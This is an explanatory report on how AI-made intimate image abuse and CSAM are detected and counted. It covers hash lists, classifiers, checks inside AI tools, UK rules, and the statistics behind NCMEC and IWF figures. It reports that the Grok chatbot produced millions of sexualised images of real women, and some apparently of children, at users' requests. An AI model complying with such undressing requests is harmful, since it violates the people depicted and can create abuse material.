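| Asking perpetrators | Yes, if they are honest | Yes, if they are honest | Yes, if they are honest |

Researchers can also search for the images themselves, which doesn't require victims to report them or even know about them. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked all 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of the European Union and found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500.

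The sex ratio is the reverse of the one in the 2026 survey, but politicians are more visible than most people, and a fake of a female minister is more likely to reach a public website than a fake of a male office worker. Some of the 147 may not have appeared in any sexual image. Shultz describes "gateway" pages that show a politician's biography and ordinary photos beside a link to a nudify tool, and some politicians may have been counted only because of such a page. The count may also be too low, because a search cannot find images that people keep on their phones or share in private groups.

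Researchers could ask the 147 politicians in the audit whether they already knew about the fakes. The answers would show what share of victims with publicly posted fakes are aware of them, a number the other methods lack. Asking would also reveal the fakes to those who had not known, so the researchers would need to offer help with removing the images.

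## How is this abuse detected without a victim's report?

Platforms, AI companies and hotlines can find abusive images without waiting for a report, but this is much easier when the images show children. A nude picture of an adult does not show whether that person consented. Most detection of adult images therefore relies on lists of pictures that victims have already identified, which leaves out anyone who does not know that a picture of them exists.

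### Matching copies against a list

Hash matching finds further copies of an image that somebody has already found. It has four steps:

1. A victim, hotline analyst or moderator identifies an abusive image.
2. Software converts the file into a hash, a string of numbers that serves as its fingerprint.
3. The organisation that runs the list adds the hash and shares the list with companies.
4. Each company computes the hash of every picture its users upload and compares it with the list. If the two match, the company blocks the picture or passes it to a moderator.

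Companies can therefore check for a picture without anyone sending them a copy of it.

The simplest hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. According to the *Explanatory memorandum* to its new rules, Ofcom recommends perceptual hashes, which record the broad pattern of a picture, so a resized copy has almost the same hash as the original.

A company that uses perceptual hashes has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Suppose each hash is a row of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures will typically differ in about 128 places, while those of a picture and its resized copy might differ in 10. If the company accepts up to 30 differences, it will catch the copy. If it accepts 60, it will also catch more heavily altered copies, along with more unrelated pictures that happen to look similar.

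Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises companies that set a loose threshold to have people check a larger share of the matches. It also advises them to review some of the pictures the software did not flag, because missed copies won't show up among the matches. The guidance gives no error rate for intimate images and sets no maximum, so companies can largely decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

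The lists for CSAM draw on a large international network. The IWF identified and hashed 317,101 images in 2025, according to The Independent's *Websites trafficking child abuse images see sharp increase in a year* (2026). INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* describes a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that exchanged more than 4.7 million records of suspected CSAM.

A synthetic image can be added to a hash list like any other image, but every new fake has its own hash. Someone with a nudify tool can make a hundred different pictures from one holiday photo, and matching the first will not detect the other 99.

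### Lists that victims build

StopNCII.org lets adults add hashes of their own pictures to a list that participating platforms check uploads against. The victim selects a picture on their phone or computer, and the software computes the hash there. According to SWGfL, which runs the service, only the hash leaves the device. Someone whose former partner is threatening to post a video can do this before he posts anything. The Revenge Porn Helpline directed clients to StopNCII in 22.5% of its 2025 cases.

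Under-18s can use NCMEC's Take It Down service to ask participating platforms to remove real or AI-made images without giving their names. The service is separate from the American law of the same name.

Both services need the victim to know about the image and have a copy of it. A woman who sent her boyfriend a selfie probably still has it, and a boy facing extortion may have the fake that the criminal sent him. Someone whose fake is circulating in a private group has no copy to hash. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a survivor called Zoe said that hashing does not help women who were drugged and raped. Some of these women now search the internet for pictures they fear exist.

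StopNCII protects about 2 million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. That is probably a small share of the images involved in this kind of abuse. In a statement published by Ofcom (2026), SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, says that over 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. If the abuse involved two images of each woman, the UK alone would account for 2 million in less than three years, and StopNCII also serves many other countries.

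Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures behind the hashes on its list, so some of the pictures may not be intimate. Ofcom's guidance calls such hashes "unverified" and says a moderator may need to look at the picture the first time one produces a match. A platform moderator may therefore see an image that the victim did not have to show the charity.

### Flagging images that nobody has seen before

A classifier is software trained on many labelled examples. It scores each new file, for instance on how likely it is to show nudity or a child, and the company decides which scores are high enough to act on. Unlike hash matching, it can flag a newly made fake.

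For images of children, nudity and apparent age are usually enough to justify sending a picture to a moderator. This method is weakest near age 18, since a 17-year-old girl and an 18-year-old woman can look the same.

For images of adults, a nudity classifier is useful mainly on platforms that ban all nudity. On a pornography site it would flag almost everything, whether or not the people shown had consented.

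Detecting that a picture was made with AI would not show whether the person depicted consented, because adults can use AI to make sexual images of themselves. Detection is also difficult. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), its chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that analysts can often identify some images as AI-made only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened.

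Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when abusive files are rare. Thorn's *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that its tools processed about 1.1 trillion files between January and June and found about 1.4 million suspected CSAM files, or roughly one in 780,000. Suppose a classifier scans a billion files, 1,300 of them are abusive, and it finds 90% of those, or 1,170. If it also wrongly flags more than 1,170 of the other files, or about one in 855,000, most of its alarms will be false.

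| Share of harmless files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of all flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 92% |

The same software's flags are much more often correct where abuse is more common. On a forum where one file in 100 is abusive, about 90% of the files flagged by a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 would be abusive. Companies can therefore reduce false alarms by using classifiers mainly on accounts or groups that already look suspicious.

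### Checks inside AI tools

An AI company can intervene before an abusive image exists. It can search its training data for CSAM, compare the photos that users upload with hash lists, check the wording of requests, and run a classifier on each picture before the user sees it.

In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies had found in AI training data, not counting a large batch from Amazon that contained no usable information. In more than 30,000 reports, users had uploaded a file with a written request in an attempt to make CSAM, and in more than 145,000 they had used AI on an existing CSAM file without a written request. These figures do not show how many attempts went undetected.

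A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague usually uploads an ordinary photo, which will not match any list of known abuse images. The company has to recognise that the photo shows a real person and that the user is asking to undress them. It can refuse all such requests without finding out whether the person consented. This would protect victims who don't know they are being targeted and so can't ask for help, and adults who wanted nude pictures of themselves would lose little.

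These checks are much less useful for finding victims. The company knows whose account made the request but often not who is in the photo, so it usually cannot warn that person. One man may also try 20 times with the same picture, so the number of refused requests is a poor measure of the number of victims.

The checks work only when requests pass through the company's systems. Some models run entirely on a person's own computer, where nobody else sees the output unless the user shares it. The IWF warns that the small add-on files that let a model reproduce a particular face can also circulate privately, independently of the site that first hosted them.

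The makers of nudify tools have little reason to add checks, since their tools are sold to undress people. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making or supplying such a tool carries up to three years in prison, but a supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. That gives general-purpose AI companies a legal reason to add checks, because a court could consider whether their product is such a tool.

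The UK government is also letting designated bodies, such as the IWF, test whether AI models can produce CSAM. Testers need legal protection because a successful test could create an illegal image. Ministers have a new power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots it does not yet cover, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

### Searches by hotlines

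Hotline analysts follow up tips from the public and search for CSAM themselves. They decide whether each image is illegal and, if it is, hash it and ask the company hosting it to take it down. Unlike most organisations, the IWF has legal permission to view and keep such images.

In 2025 its analysts classed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-made images, the reverse of the pattern in Report Remove. The totals depend on where the analysts look and for how long, so the growth in videos may not exactly match the growth in abuse.

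Searches often begin with somebody else's report. At the hotline run by eco, a German internet industry association, staff found more than 15,000 cases through their own research, mostly while following up earlier reports, according to heise online's *Illegal content on the internet*. Almost half of the hotline's notices came from other INHOPE members. A website is harder to find if nobody has reported it and it has no links to a reported site.

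Companies also share leads with each other. Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) reports more than 350,000 enforcement actions through Lantern, a programme for exchanging warning signs of child exploitation. If one platform bans an account for grooming children, another can check whether the same person has an account there.

Images of adults are much harder to search for in this way, because an analyst looking through a pornography site cannot tell which women agreed to appear on it. The Helpline therefore relies on its clients' cases. It is also working with the UK Foreign Office to pilot a clearing centre where charities around the world can share hashes and web addresses, as Mortimer describes in the Helpline's annual report.

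### Which methods reach the places where images circulate

In the Helpline's 2025 data on where clients' images were shared, general pornography sites accounted for 26.8% and private channels for 19.6%. Public Instagram posts (8.4%), public Facebook posts (6.5%) and X (6.2%) together accounted for another 21.1%.

Large social networks are the easiest places to detect this abuse, because they can scan public posts and their owners usually deal with regulators. Pornography sites can run the same scanning software, but some ignore requests to remove images. When a site based abroad refuses to cooperate, adding an image's hash to a list does not remove the image from that site.

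End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and some other services use, is the main obstacle to detection in private channels. Only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company's computers handle a picture only in scrambled form and cannot compute a useful hash from it. The company can still act if a recipient reports the message.

| Method | What it needs | Can it find an image that the victim does not know about? |
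|---|---|---|
| Lists made by hotlines | An analyst has already identified the image | Yes, mainly for children |
| Lists made by victims | The victim has a copy | No |
| Classifiers | The company can read the file | Yes for children; for adults, mainly where the site bans nudity |
| Checks by AI companies | The request goes through the company's systems | Yes, but the company may not know who she is |
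| Searches by hotlines | Analysts can open the page | Yes for children; rarely for adults |

No method in the table detects a fake of an adult made on someone's own computer and shared in an encrypted chat, unless somebody in the chat reports it or a copy appears elsewhere.

### The UK's hashing rules

The UK is introducing hash matching for adult images through two sets of rules. Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 set out how companies can meet their existing legal duties. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives platforms a new deadline for removing images and lets ministers create a national register of them.

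Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services, including some search engines and some sites and apps where users post pictures, use a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's. A company can choose another method but must show that it works equally well. Companies that fail in their duties risk fines of up to 10% of their global annual revenue.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 May 2026 | Ofcom decides to recommend hash matching for intimate images |
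| 1 June 2026 | A minister lays the change before Parliament |
| 29 June 2026 | The Act's 48-hour removal duty and its powers over hashes and a register come into force |
| 9 September 2026 | Ofcom opens an enforcement programme |
| 30 September 2026 | Ofcom's hash-matching recommendation takes effect |
| By the end of 2026 | Ofcom plans to consult on adding the 48-hour duty to its codes |
| No date in the Act | Duties on companies to share hashes; the register |

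Compliance was uneven in the first weeks. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), last updated on 26 October, reports that the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and that several were adopting StopNCII's system. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult sites. Other services had blocked visitors from the UK, which leaves the images online elsewhere and makes it harder for a British woman to check whether a site has pictures of her.

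Under the Act, platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid report, along with any copies they identify as "the same, or substantially the same". Unlike the American duty, this wording should also cover slightly edited versions. But the report must come from the person shown or someone acting for them. During the bill's final stages, Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, proposed that companies publish the share of content they remove within 48 hours (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The section that creates the removal duty does not require this, though Ofcom has separate powers to demand transparency reports.

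The Act requires ministers to designate at least one "trusted flagger", an organisation that can tell internet companies which images are non-consensual. Ministers may also make regulations requiring platforms to send hashes to that organisation, and may set up a register that companies would have to check. The maximum fine for breaking the register's rules would be £3 million. Mortimer overstates these provisions in writing that the Act mandates the hashing of intimate images and the sharing of those hashes across the industry.

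According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers intend first to name the Revenge Porn Helpline as a trusted flagger, which would give legal backing to work it already does. They will then study how a register could work before deciding whether to create one.

The register is meant to deal with sites that refuse to remove images. Possessing CSAM is a crime, so internet providers can block it without working out whether anyone consented. For adult images, the offence lies in acts such as sharing a picture without consent. Internet providers therefore believe that they cannot judge which of these images are illegal, and that rules requiring them to treat all internet traffic equally prevent them from blocking any of them. The Act allows regulations that would require providers to block images on the register, so British users could no longer open a picture that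 a foreign site had refused to delete.

The register could include some images that their victims do not know about. The trusted flagger needs to hear from the person shown, or their representative, before it reports an image it has identified itself. But it could also pass on hashes of images that platforms had independently judged to be non-consensual. How often that happens will depend on whether platforms can make that judgement without hearing from the victim.

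### Objections to wider scanning

Most of the privacy dispute is about private messages. A company that offers end-to-end encryption could check each picture on the user's phone against a list of known abuse images before sending it. Apple announced such a system in 2021 for photos uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped it in 2022 after objections from security researchers and privacy groups. Opponents argue that the software would search everyone's pictures to catch a few offenders, and that a government could later add other material, such as political images, to the list. Supporters reply that the software reveals nothing about pictures that do not match, and that without it, platforms cannot see what abusers send through encrypted services. The IWF wants companies that offer end-to-end encryption to adopt safety tools.

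Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone independent can check what is on the list. For CSAM, a body with legal permission to view the images could do so. StopNCII's list is harder to check because it contains hashes of pictures the charity has never seen, and asking victims for the pictures would defeat the purpose of the service.

Under current British law, Ofcom's codes cannot recommend that companies scan users' private messages, so the new hash-matching measure does not cover them. Ofcom has a separate power to order companies to use approved technology against CSAM, including in private messages. Ofcom says it can use this power only after a minister has approved minimum standards of accuracy and an accreditation process has found technologies that meet them.

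Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* includes criticisms of the accuracy standards too. One concern is that detection software may work less well on older and cheaper phones. Another is that outside developers may be unable to test their software on the service that will use it. If so, a tool could pass the accreditation test and still make more mistakes in use.

People can lose their accounts and income because of wrongful flags. Ofcom's guidance tells companies to consider both, as well as how quickly they can reverse a mistake. Adult performers are particularly at risk, because someone could submit the hash of a lawful picture out of spite. The rules for a register may cover reports made in bad faith. The Act requires the rules to let companies appeal against fines, but leaves ministers to decide whether anyone can appeal against the listing of an image.

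Human review is the usual safeguard, but it can delay removal, and it means another person sees the victim's image. Ofcom accepts in its guidance that a company may be right to have people check fewer matches when it has good reason to trust its software and the harm is severe.

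## Do platform detection figures fill the gap?

Detection figures fill some of the gap for children and very little for adults. The largest dataset is the CyberTipline, where AI-linked reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which says none of them concerned AI-generated material. No comparable dataset covers adults, and the best evidence comes from researchers who sampled the images that Grok posted publicly on X.

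### What the 1.5 million reports were about

Companies file almost all CyberTipline reports. In 2025 they sent 21.2 million, while the public sent about 170,000, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Only about 5,700 came directly from victims. A report counts as AI-linked if AI played any part in the suspected exploitation, even if nobody made an image with it. NCMEC breaks down the AI-linked reports of 2025 as follows:

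| What the report concerned | Reports | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 | 73% |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 10% |
| An AI link, but AI's role unclear | 133,000 | 9% |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 | 2% |
| CSAM that other companies found in AI training data | 12,000 | 0.8% |
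| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Total of the listed categories | 1,430,000 | 95% |

The listed categories fall about 70,000 short of the total. Every figure is a rounded minimum, so rounding could explain the difference if Amazon's true number was nearer 1.17 million. Or the missing reports may be ones where AI's role was unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes an index by Childlight, a child-safety institute, that counts more than 400,000 reports without Amazon's. NCMEC could not determine AI's role in over 200,000 of those. Subtracting the 197,000 reports in the five clear categories from 400,000 leaves 203,000, which is the 133,000 in the table plus the missing 70,000.

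The number of reports about AI-made abuse images depends on which categories we count. The strictest count is the 7,000 reports in which users had generated or possessed such material. Adding the 30,000 reports of attempts to generate it gives 37,000. NCMEC's annual report gives 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM, which matches those 37,000 plus the 145,000 reports about existing CSAM files. Some of the 145,000 may not belong in that total, because someone who uploads an abuse photo to a chatbot without typing anything may not have been trying to make a new one.

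### The Amazon reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, including 380,000 from Amazon. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. According to Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, other news reports repeated the claim, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report AI-made CSAM, suspected that the reports had a different explanation.

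In late January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known CSAM and reporting the matches to NCMEC. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025, so at least 78% of that total did not involve AI-generated images.

Many of the matches may not have been CSAM either. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. The statement does not give the percentage.

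Pfefferkorn blamed the misunderstanding partly on NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, ticking it means the company believes the file contains AI-generated content. But companies also tick it when they find known CSAM in training data, when a user types a request for abuse images, or when someone tries to upload a known image with a prompt. A company can explain why it ticked the box in a free-text field, but may not when software files the reports. NCMEC had told Pfefferkorn and her colleagues about the ambiguity in February 2025, five months before the headlines.

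NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multiyear rebuild of the reporting system, partly to collect more detail. It added that a better form would not help if companies left it mostly blank. Amazon's reports had not included the matching file or even its hash, and NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up this reporting channel, that the reports would not contain enough information to act on. The data came from third parties, so Amazon could not identify who had posted an image. It had used a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its others. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the volume raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards Amazon had.

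Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM reports. NCMEC's full-year breakdown, published two months later, complicates this. Companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025 and 400,000 over the full year, which implies roughly 295,000 in the second half, nearly three times as many. However, NCMEC could not tell what role AI had played in about half of these companies' reports.

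The growth since 2024 also depends on how we treat Amazon:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-linked reports | 67,000 | 1,500,000 | 22-fold |
| Amazon removed from 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold |
| Amazon removed from both years, if it marked all its 2024 reports as AI-linked | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold |

Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. We don't know how many it marked as AI-linked, so the growth among other companies was between 6-fold and 11-fold.

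### Why companies label so few files

From 2023 to 2025, companies labeled about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff labeled about 158,000. Even if staff agreed with every company label, the companies identified only about 7% of the files that NCMEC did.

Companies linked 1.5 million reports to AI in one year but labeled only 11,000 files as AI-made in three. These figures are compatible because a report can be linked to AI without including an AI-made file, and Amazon's reports included no files at all. A report can also include an AI-made file without being linked to AI. A social network may report a picture that its software has flagged as child abuse without noticing that it is synthetic, and it doesn't need to notice, since the law requires a report either way.

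Labels matter to investigators, who need to know whether a picture shows a child who may be in danger now. They also affect estimates of AI's share of the problem. NCMEC's count of AI-made files is about 14 times the number that companies labeled as such.

NCMEC's count may also be too low because it includes only images that someone has recognised as synthetic, which is becoming harder to do. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts used to look for an overly polished style, but in 2025 they also saw AI images that were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. If AI models improve faster than analysts' ability to recognise their output, the number of files labelled as AI-made could fall while the true number rises.

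### What hotline analysts find

IWF's analysts review each image before counting it, so their totals avoid the confusion over Amazon's reports. They found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). But the number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

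The different types of file moved in opposite directions:

| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-made CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265-fold |
| Images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The approximate figures for 2024 are calculated from the 14% rise and the 13 videos. On these figures, the number of AI-made images appears to have fallen by about a third in a year when IWF warned of record levels. Offenders may have switched to video as the tools improved, or analysts may have found fewer large collections. IWF says that some people generate large sets of images of the same child, so a single web page can change the annual total substantially.

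The number of images has since risen again. IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 12,600, or 1.8 times the 2024 figure, a smaller rise than over 2025.

AI-made images were only 1% of the 449,298 images that IWF recorded as child sexual abuse in 2025, so even a low rate of misclassification could change the count substantially. If analysts had mistaken one in a hundred of the other 444,712 images for photographs when they were AI-made, the true number of AI images would be about 9,000, nearly double the published figure.

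AI-made images were also more severe on average. Analysts put 23% of them in Category A, the most serious class in UK law, compared with 15% of other images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was 65% for AI videos. Counting files therefore understates how serious the AI-made material is compared with the rest.

### Why detection counts change

A detection count can change without any change in abuse, just as a count of victims' reports can. For example, companies may scan more files, accept looser matches or come under a new legal duty to report.

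American law requires companies to report suspected CSAM they become aware of, but using NCMEC's hash list to search for it is voluntary, so scanning effort varies widely. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 reported anything in 2025, and 78 had access to the hash list at the end of the year. Five companies sent more than 75% of all company reports, an average of about 3.2 million each. If one of them stopped scanning, the total could fall by millions even if its users shared as much abuse material as before.

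The threshold can matter even more. Suppose a company scans a billion pictures, of which 10,000 are known CSAM:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM found | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | 100 | 100,000 |
| Total matches reported | 8,100 | 109,500 |

The company reports nearly 14 times as many matches with the loose threshold, although it has found only 1,500 more abuse images. The loose threshold may be sensible for cleaning training data, because losing 100,000 harmless pictures out of a billion makes little difference. But the same matches are misleading when the company sends them to NCMEC as suspected CSAM without checking them.

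New legal duties have had a large effect on other CyberTipline figures. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM. Trafficking reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes this rise to the Act and says the new figures give a more realistic picture of how many children are being trafficked online. It does not claim that trafficking itself grew 12-fold. The same caution should apply to AI-linked reports, since companies have only recently begun to scan training data and requests to AI tools.

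File counts are also a poor guide to the number of victims because people share the same files repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. One child's abuse images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

### Sampling what Grok posted

Researchers could measure Grok's image output in the winter of 2025–26 because Grok posted its images publicly on X. xAI had added an image-editing feature, and on 31 December the company's owner, Elon Musk, shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. These figures come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis based on data from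 the analytics company Tweet Binder.

The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and one to identify which were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates 3 million sexualised images over 11 days instead of nine. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, and its AI tool judged 65% of the sample to be sexualised.

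A third sample comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. It covers 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, so it includes several days before the surge. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar results. People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of these people were women.

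The two estimates of the total differ by 1.2 million images. CCDH's is higher partly because it included men and children. If 81% of its 3 million images showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, it found about 2.4 million images of women. CCDH's two extra days and its looser definition of "sexualised", which included anyone in swimwear, could explain the remaining gap of 0.6 million.

None of these figures counts only non-consensual images. CCDH did not examine the users' requests, so its total includes images that people requested of themselves, images that were already sexual before Grok edited them, and images of people who do not exist. The figures also count images, not victims. 1.8 million images would show 900,000 women if each woman appeared in two, and 180,000 if each appeared in ten.

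Estimates for children are less certain because they rest on few images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of very young-looking women and girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge, and the two projects judged age differently, so neither figure is clearly better.

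### A closer look at consent

Fontana and colleagues came closer to counting non-consensual images because they examined the requests as well as the resulting images. They asked X for data under EU law in late 2025, but X refused. In February and March 2026, they instead used ten accounts to collect public conversations, including 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve.

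An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, so 42% of the model's flags were wrong. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them leaves 1,469, or 2.9% of all the conversations. The researchers could not confirm consent in any individual case. Some users who wrote "put her in a bikini" may have had permission, and some who claimed to be the person in the picture may have been lying.

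The images from another 1,436 conversations had disappeared before the team could analyse them. Users may have deleted some, and X may have removed others for breaking its rules. If all the missing images had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8% instead of about 3%. X's moderation can therefore make abuse look rarer in a sample collected later.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for about a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine users would have cut the count by about a fifth, but if they repeatedly targeted the same people, it might have protected far less than a fifth of the victims.

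The low share is not directly comparable with the 41% and 65% from early January. X restricted Grok's image tools to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced measures to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Fontana and colleagues also used a stricter test, counting only cases in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied.

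Some of the abuse may have moved where researchers could not see it. The restrictions on X did not cover Grok's website and app, where users could still make sexual images in private. A sample of public posts would show a fall in abuse even if everyone had switched to the app. However, researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

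### Which victims detection reaches

Detection can reach child victims who would never have reported anything. NCMEC says more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. If a stepfather makes fake images of a child on his phone, an AI company can see what he uploads even if the child never sees the images.

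A report can still fail such a child, as one lawsuit described by Techdirt alleges. In it, a girl in Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo taken when she was 11. The suit says that xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February 2026 but included only the original, ordinary photo. It also claims that xAI did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address, which could have identified the stepfather quickly. A court has yet to test these claims.

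Poor reports are a wider problem. In 2025, more than 10% of company reports to the CyberTipline lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC says this was true of more than half the reports from some companies, including xAI and Amazon AI Services, though it says both improved in early 2026. In a July 2026 court filing, xAI said its 73,604 reports to NCMEC so far that year had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although several reports can concern the same person and some investigations will take longer.

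The images that IWF's analysts find are mostly of girls, while those that children send to Report Remove are mostly of boys. Adding the two totals would not give the number of victims, because some children would appear in both and many would appear in neither.

For adults, detection rarely finds anyone who has not already come forward. American companies must report suspected child abuse to the CyberTipline, but that duty does not cover intimate images of adults, so there is no central count. According to AI Forensics, X says it checks uploads against StopNCII's hash list. That check would not have stopped Grok's edits, because they were all new images.

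Sampling Grok's posts found images of women who had not reported them and may not have known about them. Private individuals made up about 23% of the people targeted in the study by Fontana and colleagues, but the AI model labeled public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so the true share could be quite different. The samples were also used to estimate how many images existed. Those estimates are useful to regulators, but a woman cannot learn from them whether someone has made an image of her.

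The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not close this gap, because it depends on requests from victims. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* questions whether the Act covers pictures of women in bikinis, which were among the most common edits. A woman who finds and reports a picture that falls outside the legal definition might have no right to have it removed.
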